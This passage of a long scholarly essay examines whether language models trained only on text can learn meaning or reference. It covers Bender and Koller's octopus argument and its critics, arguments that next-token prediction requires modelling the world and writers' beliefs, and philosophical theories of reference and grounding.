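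Steps 5 and 7 are separate claims, one that the octopus lacks meaning however well it performs, and the other that it will eventually perform badly. Bender and Koller separate them in the catapult example, where the octopus's reply satisfies A but the octopus still understands nothing, and again when they discuss machine translation. In 2018, researchers built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if such systems ever matched those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They would then infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

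Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus would fail also distinguishes them from the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Searle assumes that the answers are perfect and denies that anyone in the room understands them. Bender and Koller deny that a system could learn to answer so well from form alone.

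Bender and Koller emphasize different points. Michael's (2020) critical essay *To Dissect an Octopus* quotes their messages from an online chat at the conference where they presented the paper. Bender wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from the octopus's input. Koller agreed with a summary that some test will always tell the form-based system apart, and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose it.

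### Would the octopus fail?

To illustrate, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with A's plea. It produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for help and the survivalist begins to answer, and printed the first five continuations GPT-2 generated. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In three others, he tells him to go back to civilisation for his gun, to hold the sticks over his head until his heart stops, or to strap them to his chest and run. The fifth includes a hashtag and turns into a news report about a stray grizzly.

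They also prompted GPT-2 with "Three plus five equals". Of its five continuations, four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

That prediction was wrong. In June 2020, a month before the conference, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the paper's prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt's wording, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also cites 2023 work by Lee and colleagues on transformers that learned to add whole numbers. He concludes that if there are barriers to learning world models from observation, nobody understands them well.

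The computer scientist Yejin Choi told Quanta Magazine that in a paper of hers from late 2023, the GPT models of the day seemed good at multiplication but became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. That was a limit on what those models had learned, and it doesn't show that the rule is missing from the text. As with unit tests, the answer to an arithmetic problem is itself text.

The bear example is harder to judge. Michael gives GPT-3 little credit for its advice, because the example was meant to test how someone copes with a new situation, and a model might recall what the US National Park Service tells hikers. But he doesn't think GPT-2's bad advice proves much either. The octopus learns to imitate B and is tested on imitating B. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with a man shouting about a bear could well be a comic story. A model might have the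 information needed for good advice and still assign a high probability to a joke. He notes that even an atom-for-atom copy of a person would fail a test that demanded only true statements if its task were to predict web text.

The octopus also has far less to read than a language model. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) move it to a transatlantic internet cable and let it read all the text that has passed through in 20 years. They ask whether it would then be so unrealistic for the octopus to say something useful about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller had already replied that the amount of form is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. But listening longer does not make up for a lack of variety. If A and B never mention bears, the octopus will never read about them, whereas the internet has survival manuals, hunters' memoirs and zoology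 textbooks.

B is not on A's island, can't see the bear or the sticks, and receives the same message as the octopus. Unlike the octopus, B has past experience of sticks, fights and perhaps bears. Other people have written down a great deal of that kind of experience, and an octopus on the internet cable could read it. Some of the experience is lost in the writing, but that loss is a matter of degree.

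The paper also replies that, because people always have new things to say, an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This assumes that without meaning, the octopus could only respond from a memorised list. But a short rule is enough to answer infinitely many addition questions. Similarly, the newspaper reader who carried only the number 0.59 could respond to any run of closure notices without having memorised any.

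In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) question whether the test measures understanding. Many fluent English speakers don't know how to fight a bear with sticks, so a person might fail the test, and a system that fails it might still understand the language. Sugawara and Tsugita add that nobody can prove there is a situation in which the octopus must fail.

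The remaining claim, that a system trained only on text would fail some test, is hard to refute because no number of passed tests can disprove it. The octopus in the story probably would fail, since it has read only the messages between two people. The one specific prediction about all language models concerned arithmetic, and it was proved wrong within weeks.

### If the octopus succeeded

Suppose the octopus on the internet cable gives A excellent advice. Sahlgren and Carlsson think it is a mistake to ask whether the octopus "really" understands, because there is more than one kind of understanding. They call this mistake the singleton fallacy. If a person carrying boxes towards a door calls out "Door!", one listener might be able to use the word correctly in sentences, another to point to the door, and another to realise that the person wants help. They call these abilities structural,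 referential and social understanding, and add a possible fourth kind, the ability to carry out the action. A language model has the structural kind, but they agree that it couldn't recognise a real bear and is confined to a "purely textual reality".

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether structural understanding counts as understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson give the example of a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables. It has intents of a sort and can classify customers' replies into a short list of intents. If understanding means recovering intents, they argue, this chatbot understands more than a language model with near-human scores in reading comprehension, which they consider absurd. A defender of the octopus argument could answer that the chatbot has only a tiny part of the meaning relation, and that its programmers put it there.

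They also argue against premise 3 more directly. If a speaker's intent affects what she says, it leaves a trace in the text, and a model can learn that trace. Without such traces, they say, communication would be impossible. Intent surely does leave traces in this way, but a trace may not be enough. In the example of the single newspaper reporter, the weather affects what the unreliable reporter writes, yet no number of back issues reveals how often it rains. People who communicate also have information beyond the text, as the photographer's model does.

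Sahlgren and Carlsson argue further that if "real" understanding made no difference to behaviour, it would not matter whether a system had it. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, explaining what a system does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Their example is a robotic doorman that hears "Door!", sees the boxes and opens the door. They would find it strange to deny that the robot understood. But the robot has learned from images as well as text, and has been trained to recognise intents. Bender and Koller accept that a system with such data could learn some meaning, so the doorman doesn't count against their argument. Bender and Koller also warn that people are quick to see meaning in a machine's output. Users of ELIZA, a simple conversational program from the 1960s, became attached to it even though they knew what it was.

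Guerzhoy defends the octopus by comparing it to an astronomer. Early astronomers recorded lights moving across the sky without knowing what moved them, and went through many wrong theories before they found a good one. Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, helped them choose. The octopus could likewise consider every possible account of life above the sea and choose the simplest one that explains the messages. It can't experiment, but much of Kepler's data came from Tycho Brahe's earlier observations. Guerzhoy asks his students how the octopus might begin. It could notice that some words correlate with the tides, which it can feel. If using the tides is cheating, it could perhaps start with π or the gravitational constant, which appear in conversations about physics.

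This is a serious answer to premise 4, because a learner that prefers simple theories can draw conclusions that its data don't establish. But those conclusions may be false. A reader of the single reporter's newspaper who applied Occam's razor would conclude that the reporter is honest, which is false in the wetter of the two worlds. The octopus also has a harder task than the astronomers, who could see the lights they were theorising about. It has to work out what the messages are about as well as how those things behave.

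Bender has continued to argue that text alone teaches only form. By 2021 she had coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings linguistic forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. In a magazine profile, *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), she says that people have built machines that "mindlessly generate text" but have not learned to stop imagining a mind behind it. She defended the same view in a public debate, *Parrots vs. Sparks* (Computer History Museum), and in 2025 she told Quanta Magazine that the turn to chatbots was "a dead end". Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that on any plausible reading the "stochastic parrot" slogan implies no fundamental limit on a model's cognition or on the grounding of its words.

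Her best-known opponent on this question, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning, rejects premise 1. He told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a narrow view. He favours a distributional account, in which you give the meaning of a word by describing the contexts in which it appears. If this account is right, the octopus has been learning meaning.

### Language that needs no world

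The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further than Manning, but starts from a description of language models that Bender could accept. In the May 2026 essay *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, Barenholtz calls such a model blind, deaf and without a body. It represents each word as a point in a space of many dimensions, where only the point's position relative to all the others matters. The model stores where "red" stands in relation to "blood", "stop" and "orange", but nothing about what red looks like. Under the octopus argument, this kind of gap means that the model lacks meaning, whereas Barenholtz infers that language never depended on a link to the world.

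Barenholtz imagines archaeologists who find clay tablets in a lost script and discover that they can predict the right-hand side of each tablet from the symbols on the left-hand side alone. He holds that language models have revealed the same property in human language, which he calls "autogenerative", and that people probably use it too when they talk. In his view, words have meaning through the further language, mental images and, in the end, coordinated action they produce.

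The success of language models supports part of this argument. They produce fluent text without ever having seen anything, so fluency doesn't require perception. But it doesn't follow that text alone teaches only form, because a record can describe something outside itself even when its later entries are predictable from its earlier ones. A table of high tides describes the sea, and its earlier rows are enough to calculate the later ones because the sea is regular.

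Phillip Hart, a reader commenting on Barenholtz's essay, similarly objects that the structure a model learns came from people who learned words by hearing others use them for things around them. A model might not need that history once the text exists, but the text would not have its structure without it. Barenholtz's remaining claim, about how a system can produce language, is compatible with the view that the language describes the world.

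### Missing information and missing reference

Premise 3 is a claim about information, and whether it is true depends on the text. It holds for Java code stripped of every output and for an octopus whose two correspondents never mention bears, but it fails for arithmetic. The thought experiment cannot show whether it holds for a collection as varied as the internet, because that depends on how far the distribution of text narrows down the worlds that could have produced it.

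Premise 1 is about reference, at least where the intents concern things like bears and coconuts. More text alone would not satisfy someone who holds this premise, because even if the octopus had a world model that included bears, they could still ask what makes its internal states about bears and not about a pattern in the cable traffic.

If the octopus also gave A good advice, Bender and Koller would have to either accept that it had learned meaning, which contradicts step 5, or abandon premise 6 and say that good advice doesn't require meaning, as they were prepared to say about translation. If they chose the second option, no evidence about performance could count against their claim about meaning, but the claim could no longer be used to predict what a language model will be unable to do.

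Premise 1 also doesn't require the octopus's link to the world to come through its own sight. A sees the bear and writes "bear", and her message reaches the octopus, so a causal chain leads from the bear to the octopus. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots* draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke's work to argue that a language model's words can refer. Bender and Koller's story includes such a causal chain, but they never ask whether it could be enough.

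## The argument that predicting text requires modelling its causes

The bear causes A's message, which gives the octopus a reason to learn about bears. It would predict the word "bear" better if it could tell when one was near. Some researchers generalise this into an argument about the training task, leaving aside the question of meaning. They argue that because the world causes people to write what they write, a system that predicts their writing well enough must have learned about the world.

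### Projections, shadows and hashes

In 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether a system that learns to predict what people write could ever surpass them. Sutskever thought it could. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He granted that the model learns statistics, but argued that compressing them requires understanding what in the world produces them. He thought, for example, that a system could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from predicting the next token.

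He mentions compression because a good predictor can be used to shorten a file. A program that gives the correct next token a probability of one half needs one bit to record it, and one that gives it a probability of one eighth needs three. These bit counts are the loss described earlier, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

Sutskever made the same case in March 2023 to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA. In Alan Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. Someone who has understood the plot will predict the name better than someone who hasn't. If there are eight suspects, a reader who thinks them all equally likely has a loss of three bits on the name, compared with a loss near zero for a reader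 who has solved the case.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples uses a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. The computation is quick, but for a well-designed hash there is no practical way to recover the text. If a web page lists hashes, each followed by its text, whoever wrote the page started with the text and computed the hash. But the hash comes first on the page, so a language model would have to break it to predict the text. Yudkowsky's other example is a list of numbers, each the product of two primes and followed by those primes. Predicting the primes requires factorising the number, which is harder than the multiplication that produced it.

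AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing case histories of a new disease that they don't understand at all. The doctors only have to record what they see, but someone trying to predict the next line of their notes would do better by understanding the disease.

Yudkowsky's lists come from hidden calculations on other text or numbers, so they are weak evidence that predicting text requires modelling things like rivers and bears. The case notes are more relevant, as are the news stories and scientific results he also mentions, because what comes next in them depends on what happened in a ward, a town or a laboratory. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with the general claim that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

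### From low loss to causes

The argument starts from the premise that a model with a low enough loss gives each possible next token nearly its true probability. To do that, the model must treat two openings differently whenever they make different continuations likely. Continuations differ because of the causes of the text, such as whether a river has flooded and whether an editor has heard about it. The argument concludes that the model must carry information about those causes.

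Any perfect predictor must treat such openings differently, which is the result about causal states. The rest of the argument is less secure because real models are not perfect predictors, some causes hardly affect the loss, and a model may be able to tell openings apart without representing what made them different.

Nobody has built a model that reaches the lowest possible loss. Yudkowsky agrees that GPT models will not factorise large numbers, but he claims that the loss would keep falling as a model gained abilities that no author had, so learning from human text does not cap a model at human level. A reader replying to his post accepted this conclusion but objected that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to what a trained system will do. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and nobody infers from this that they can. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that has read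 everything a person ever posted online and, when that person starts inventing nonsense words, assigns a 20 per cent chance to the correct next one. The same reader answered that any system with limited resources would use them on something else.

Measured loss is also a poor guide to particular abilities. Gomes and Shyam point out that the known scaling laws predict how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data, but not how well the model will do on tests of reasoning. Sutskever himself said in a second interview, published in November 2025 as Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said that a 15-year-old, who has learned from a tiny fraction as much data, knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

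Whether Sutskever's 2023 claim is true depends largely on what he meant by predicting "well enough". If he meant perfectly, the claim is close to a theorem but applies to no actual model. If he meant as well as some existing model does, settling the claim requires examining that model.

### What one rare fact is worth

A fact can be important in the world and make almost no difference to the average loss. Suppose the town's bridge has a weight limit of three tonnes, and this affects the wording of one document in a million, such as a story about a lorry that had to turn back. Suppose also that in such a document, knowing the limit raises the probability of the crucial words from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 2. That is a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the average saving is

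(1/1,000,000) × 10 bits ÷ 1,000 tokens = 0.00000001 bits per token.

These inputs are assumptions, but changing any one of them tenfold would still give a tiny number. A rule of punctuation that saved one bit in every 20 tokens would lower average loss by 0.05 bits per token, as much as five million facts like the weight limit. Lacking a million such facts, each relevant to different documents, would raise a model's average loss by only 0.01 bits per token. Solving the murder saves more bits per token than knowing the weight limit, but three bits in a novel of 100,000 tokens is still only 0.00003 bits per token.

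Such facts may still be worth learning. A training collection of ten trillion tokens would contain ten billion documents of this length, and the weight limit would matter in 10,000 of them. Knowing it would save 100,000 bits in total, far more than it takes to write the limit down. Whether a model learns it depends on what else the model could use its limited capacity for and on how easily training finds it. Still, the calculation shows that a low average loss is no evidence that a model knows any particular rare fact.

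Some facts constantly affect what people write, though people also seldom state them. Few newspaper stories mention that unsupported objects fall, but stories about ladders, roofs and dropped plates would all read differently if they didn't. The loss therefore gives a model a much stronger incentive to learn that objects fall than to learn the bridge's weight limit. The incentive depends on how often and how much a fact changes what people write, which need not match how often they mention it or how much it matters to them.

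### Cheaper ways to predict

Even when a cause affects the text often, a model may find an easier way to predict its effects. Suppose that in four detective novels out of five the criminal is the character with the best alibi. A reader who knows only this, and gives that character an 80 per cent chance, ignores the clues but has an average loss of 1.3 bits on the name, less than half the baffled reader's three bits. Likewise, the newspaper reader who knew only the number 0.59 predicted closure notices without thinking about floods.

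Yudkowsky's hashes are another example. In the replies to his post, one reader described a strategy for a model that can't break hashes. It could invent a text, compute its hash, and write the hash followed by the text, which would produce a valid entry for the list. But training penalises this strategy. If a hash uses 64 characters equally often, a model that gives each a probability of 1/64 has a loss of six bits per character. A model that puts 99 per cent on the character from its own invented example is nearly always wrong, and its loss averages about 12.4 bits. Training therefore favours the model that ignores how the page's author produced the entries and predicts from character frequencies alone. That model will write a meaningless string followed by an unrelated text.

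In other cases, as with the rule for addition, the cause is the easiest thing to learn. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point. If a writer repeatedly makes the same kind of error, such as forgetting to carry a digit, the simplest way to predict the results is often to reproduce the process behind them. The argument from prediction is strongest when a simple cause has many varied effects on the text, and weakest when the cause is complicated and a rough rule predicts its effects nearly as well.

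Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares AI companies' role in shaping their systems to evolution's role in shaping people. Coding all the necessary knowledge by hand would have been inefficient, so the companies gave the systems learning algorithms, the most powerful of which is next-token prediction. On this view, next-token prediction is how a system learns, not how it works inside. The fact that a system learned by predicting text is therefore not enough to show whether it contains a model of the world or only word statistics.

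### From the flood to the sentence

Even if a model tracks what causes the text, the flood is only one of those causes. The river covers the bridge, and a reporter sees it or hears about it from the police. She comes to believe that the bridge is closed, decides to warn drivers, and chooses her words. According to *AI Opener*, NVIDIA's account of the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". That process includes every step from the flood to the words, and a model could represent some steps much better than others.

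The flood affects the reporter's words only through what she believes and intends. If a predictor already knew her belief and her intention, then also knowing the state of the river would not improve its forecast of her next word:

p(words | flood, belief, intention) = p(words | belief, intention).

If she looks out of the window halfway through the article, her belief changes too. A predictor has no direct access to her mind, so information about the river can still help it guess what she believes. But different combinations of event and belief can produce the same sentence, "The bridge is closed".

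| Source of the sentence | The bridge | What the writer believes |
|---|---|---|
| True report | Closed | It is closed |
| Honest mistake | Open | It is closed |
| Lie | Open | It is open |
| Novel | Doesn't exist | The bridge is invented |

Within a single document, the writer's beliefs and purposes usually affect the wording more than the event does. A reporter who wrongly believes that a bridge has collapsed will describe the same detour and give the same advice to drivers as one who is right. Telling the two reporters apart would not help a model predict the rest of the article, although it might help the model predict the next day's correction. Someone lying about a collapse may leave out details that readers could check, and a novelist may describe a car falling into the water.

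A single event can shape many documents by causing the beliefs of the people who write them. If a bridge is closed, a reporter, the bus company and an angry commuter will all write on that basis, so keeping track of the bridge is a compact way to predict all three. This connection fails when the writers share an error. If everyone in the town wrongly believes that the bridge is Roman, a model can predict what they write from that belief alone, and the bridge's true age may have no effect on the text.

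### Models of the people who write

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes text as the product of a writer's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. Together these give rise to an intention to communicate something, which gives rise to an utterance. The training data contain only the utterances, but Andreas claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes infers approximate and partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these then affect the text it generates.

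He illustrates this with a text that begins by discussing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone with that belief would think. The belief is false and presumably rare, so facts about rutabagas are of limited help.

Andreas also ran a small experiment with an imaginary encyclopedia, written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author and the remaining 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. A probe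 that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89 per cent of its output was A-type.

The network had learned to track a hidden cause of the text, the author's beliefs, which nobody had labelled. The experiment therefore supports the argument from prediction. It also shows that a model can represent what authors believe even when the text carries no information about whether they are right, because the procedure that generated the articles never checked whether a statement was true.

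Andreas gives a similar example from real text. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Sutskever mentioned the result to Huang as early evidence that good prediction uncovers hidden facts. The unit tracks whether the reviewer is praising the product, and praise is evidence of the product's quality only to the extent that reviewers are honest and good judges.

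For the same reason, Andreas says that we should not expect a model trained on the work of people who disagree to hold beliefs of its own. It represents the beliefs of the particular writer it is predicting. He cites TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that have a common but wrong answer on the internet. Under a standard prompt, a language model of the time answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58 per cent. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20 per cent. The model evidently had some information about how careful writers differ from careless ones. Imitating careful writers helps where they are right, but it would also reproduce any error they shared.

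A model that writes about someone who is wrong, however, needs both the person's belief and the fact. Andreas asked a version of GPT-3 to continue a story about Pat, who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then explained that this is incorrect because the chamber contains no air. Stories, corrections and court reports often describe both what happened and what somebody thought had happened. Representing both would help a model predict such texts, even if what it treats as the fact is only what reliable writers agree on.

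Andreas warns that training may also find the wrong hidden causes. Systems that learn hidden variables without labels often get them wrong, partly because several possibilities can fit the same data. He suggests that labelling a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

### Cameras that record text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) includes more of the world in its account. It starts from an example by Paul Christiano and others in which a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the image is the same as if the diamond were still there. A correct prediction of the image therefore doesn't reveal whether the diamond is safe, even if the model contains that information.

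Hubinger and his co-authors use "camera" for any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera is everything between the world and the training text, including what people put on the internet, how a company's software collects and filters it, and how the software divides it into tokens. This camera is the observation kernel defined earlier. They argue that a good predictor has to model both the camera and the world behind it, because any part of the world might later affect what the camera records.

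They argue that a capable model simulates more than a single author at a time, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. A model of the reporter that left out her town would predict her writing poorly. They expect the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in detail and remote things more crudely, since each further detail improves predictions less. This fits the calculation about the weight limit.

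Their account also implies a limit on what someone can learn by prompting such a model. A user can tell it that a bridge is open only by giving it text, such as an article reporting this. The model then infers which circumstances most likely produced the article, and these may include a mistaken reporter. Its inference depends on what other information it has. Suppose the prompt reports that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

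Hubinger and his colleagues propose this as a useful way to think about trained models, without proving that the models work this way. The alternatives they list include a loose collection of rules of thumb and a model of how tokens follow one another. In their view, any version of the rules-of-thumb account must at least explain *induction heads*, components that researchers have found in language models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next again. This is more sophisticated than a list of common phrases, but it is still a way of finding patterns in text, so it fits a model of token sequences as well as a model of the world.

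### What the text-only view can accept

Someone who holds that text alone teaches only form can accept that the loss rewards a model for tracking hidden variables, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, and that a model sorts texts by the kind of person who wrote them. On their reading, "A-type" is Andreas's own name for a variable that, in the network, only separates one group of statements from another. A predictive state could contain such variables without containing one for the state of the river.

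Bender and Koller would have more difficulty with the claim that a trained model actually recovers what writers believe and intend from their text. They define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, so evidence for that claim would count directly against their premise that form carries too little information. Their view would still hold if the model recovers only broad categories, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and not what the reviewer meant by a particular sentence. The argument from prediction doesn't settle how much a model recovers, because it gives a reason to expect a model to track intentions only as finely as they affect the wording.

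Sutskever's remarks on colour show how far the two sides can agree. He told Huang that a network which has never received an image can still tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because information about how things look slowly leaks into text. He denied that there is a sharp line between what can and can't be learned from text. He said that a person needs sight because they encounter only a billion words or so in a lifetime, while a network can make up for the lack of it by learning from trillions. The text-only view is compatible with a network learning this ordering, because the ordering alone doesn't identify the words as colours. Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, so three words with the distances between them could as easily be days. But a network trained on trillions of words has learned a far more detailed pattern, in which red also goes with blood, embarrassment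 and stop lights, and colours may be the only things that fit it.

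## What could make an internal state refer to the world

If colours are the only things that fit the pattern a network has learned for its colour words, someone who studied the network could work out which of its internal states corresponds to red. It still wouldn't follow that the state refers to red, because a state can carry information about something without referring to it.

Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, and smoke carries information about fire. But smoke can't be wrong. If a theatre's smoke machine makes someone run for the exit, the person is the one who made the mistake. Reference can also occur without information. If a train passenger overhears the name "Marta Kovacs" and asks who that is, the question is about one particular woman, though the passenger knows only her name. An account of reference has to explain what the question has that smoke lacks. It also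 has to allow for error, because people often refer to things and then say something false about them.

### The history of a word

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to something through a chain of speakers going back to its naming, not through what the current speaker knows about it. Parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name from those who already use it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which applies Kripke's theory to AI systems, stresses that a speaker late in the chain can be entirely wrong about Napoleon and still be talking about him. Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "elm". He said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that he still meant elms by "elm" because other people in his community could tell the difference.

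Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), apply this tradition to text-trained models. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false because Gödel, not Peano, proved this. Yet Luke can now use "Peano" to refer to Peano, and if he repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on a word's history in a speech community, not on the user's beliefs, experiences or ability to recognise the thing. Luke has no experience of Peano and couldn't recognise him, so on their view a language model's lack of such experiences and abilities doesn't rule out reference.

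Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that their question differs from the one Bender and Koller asked about the octopus. They ask whether the words a system produces refer to the world, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn from form how words relate to the world. A system's words could refer even if the system had never learned that relation.

A name can lose its original reference as it passes between speakers, however. Kripke's example is someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. To keep the original reference, the new user must intend to use the name as the people they learned it from did. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head but doubts that speakers' intentions are irrelevant. Luke can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so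 requiring an intention doesn't mean requiring knowledge. The dispute is then about whether a model can have even this minimal intention. Training gives it a strong tendency to use "Peano" as other people do. The model's words refer if that tendency is enough, but not if an intention also requires a mind that aims at something.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam considered a computer that converses well by text but has no senses. Its programmers have seen apples, so there is a causal path from apples to its word "apple". He thought this path was too weak for reference, partly because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if all the apples disappeared. A language model whose training has ended would do the same. But so would a hermit who didn't know the apples were gone, and his word "apple" would surely still refer to apples.

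Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion is about a model's words, not its internal states. When a copier duplicates a letter about Peano, the name on the copy refers to Peano, but nobody would say that the pattern of charge on the copier's drum is about him. Showing that a model's internal states refer requires examining what those states do.

### What a state is for

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) begins with a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains one string of shapes with other strings, so the learner only ever gets from one string to another. The same worry applies to language models, although they work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière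 ask whether those vectors could be about anything independently of how people interpret them.

*Grounding* is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about. Researchers use the term for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
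| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The meaning that two speakers settle on in conversation |
| Epistemic | Entries about dogs in a database |

They hold that only referential grounding solves Harnad's puzzle, because every other kind connects one representation to another. A stored picture of a dog or a database entry about dogs still needs its own link to dogs. A web of words can be coherent and still fail to match the actual world, so something outside the web must connect it to the world. They allow a possible exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in their relations to other expressions.

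The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) draws on theories that philosophers developed for animal brains to explain what links an internal state to the world. It reduces these theories to two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be in error, because it has no such function. Some neurons in the visual cortex, by contrast, fire when there is an edge in view, and evolution kept them because they did. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and if one fires when there is no edge, its firing is an error.

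Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a text-trained model meets the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written. A language model learns about it in the same way, but with one more step between it and the uranium. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a serious obstacle to this. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The objection is weaker if the state need only carry general information, such as that coconuts are hard and grow on palms, rather than information about the writer's present surroundings. Still, people can trace at least some of their words to things they have met. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about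 their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call a model's complete dependence on other people's reports a substantial difference from the biological case.

The second condition depends on how developers train or use the model. Training on next-token prediction gives a model the function of predicting tokens, so producing a false sentence that people often write counts as a success. When developers then tune a chatbot with human ratings, the raters judge its answers partly for truthfulness, so a false answer can count as a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think this stage supplies the missing function.

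They suggest, more cautiously, that a prompt can do the same temporarily. A user might give a model several colour names with their numerical codes, then ask for the code for "cyan". The correct answer depends on the colour and not only on what people tend to write. The function disappears when the task ends. They also think prediction alone might be enough in a few narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the position of the pieces is the best way to predict legal moves.

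Their account implies, oddly, that giving a system images or a robot body doesn't guarantee reference. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, fails the test because its training gave it no function beyond that matching. SayCan uses a language model to instruct a robot, but nobody adjusted the model according to whether the robot brought the apple it was asked for, so the robot's successes don't affect what the model's states refer to.

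In a comment under the Brains Blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that people write the training text, set the targets and interpret the output, so meaning still enters from outside. Coelho Mollo and Millière had an answer in the original paper. They ask whether a model's states have meaning, not where that meaning came from, and people also get the word "uranium" from others.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Raters reward answers they believe, so tuning might give a state the function of matching their beliefs rather than the facts. Williams describes a parallel problem about frogs, which snap at any small black thing that flies past. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that the frog's target is food, because catching food preserved the habit, whereas the food just happened to be small and black. For a chatbot, the same reasoning gives different results for different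 subjects. When raters look up an answer, its truth helps explain why training preserved the state that produced it. If everyone involved wrongly believes that a town's bridge is Roman, only that shared belief explains why training preserved the state. A single round of tuning might therefore connect some of a model's states to the world and others only to what people believe.

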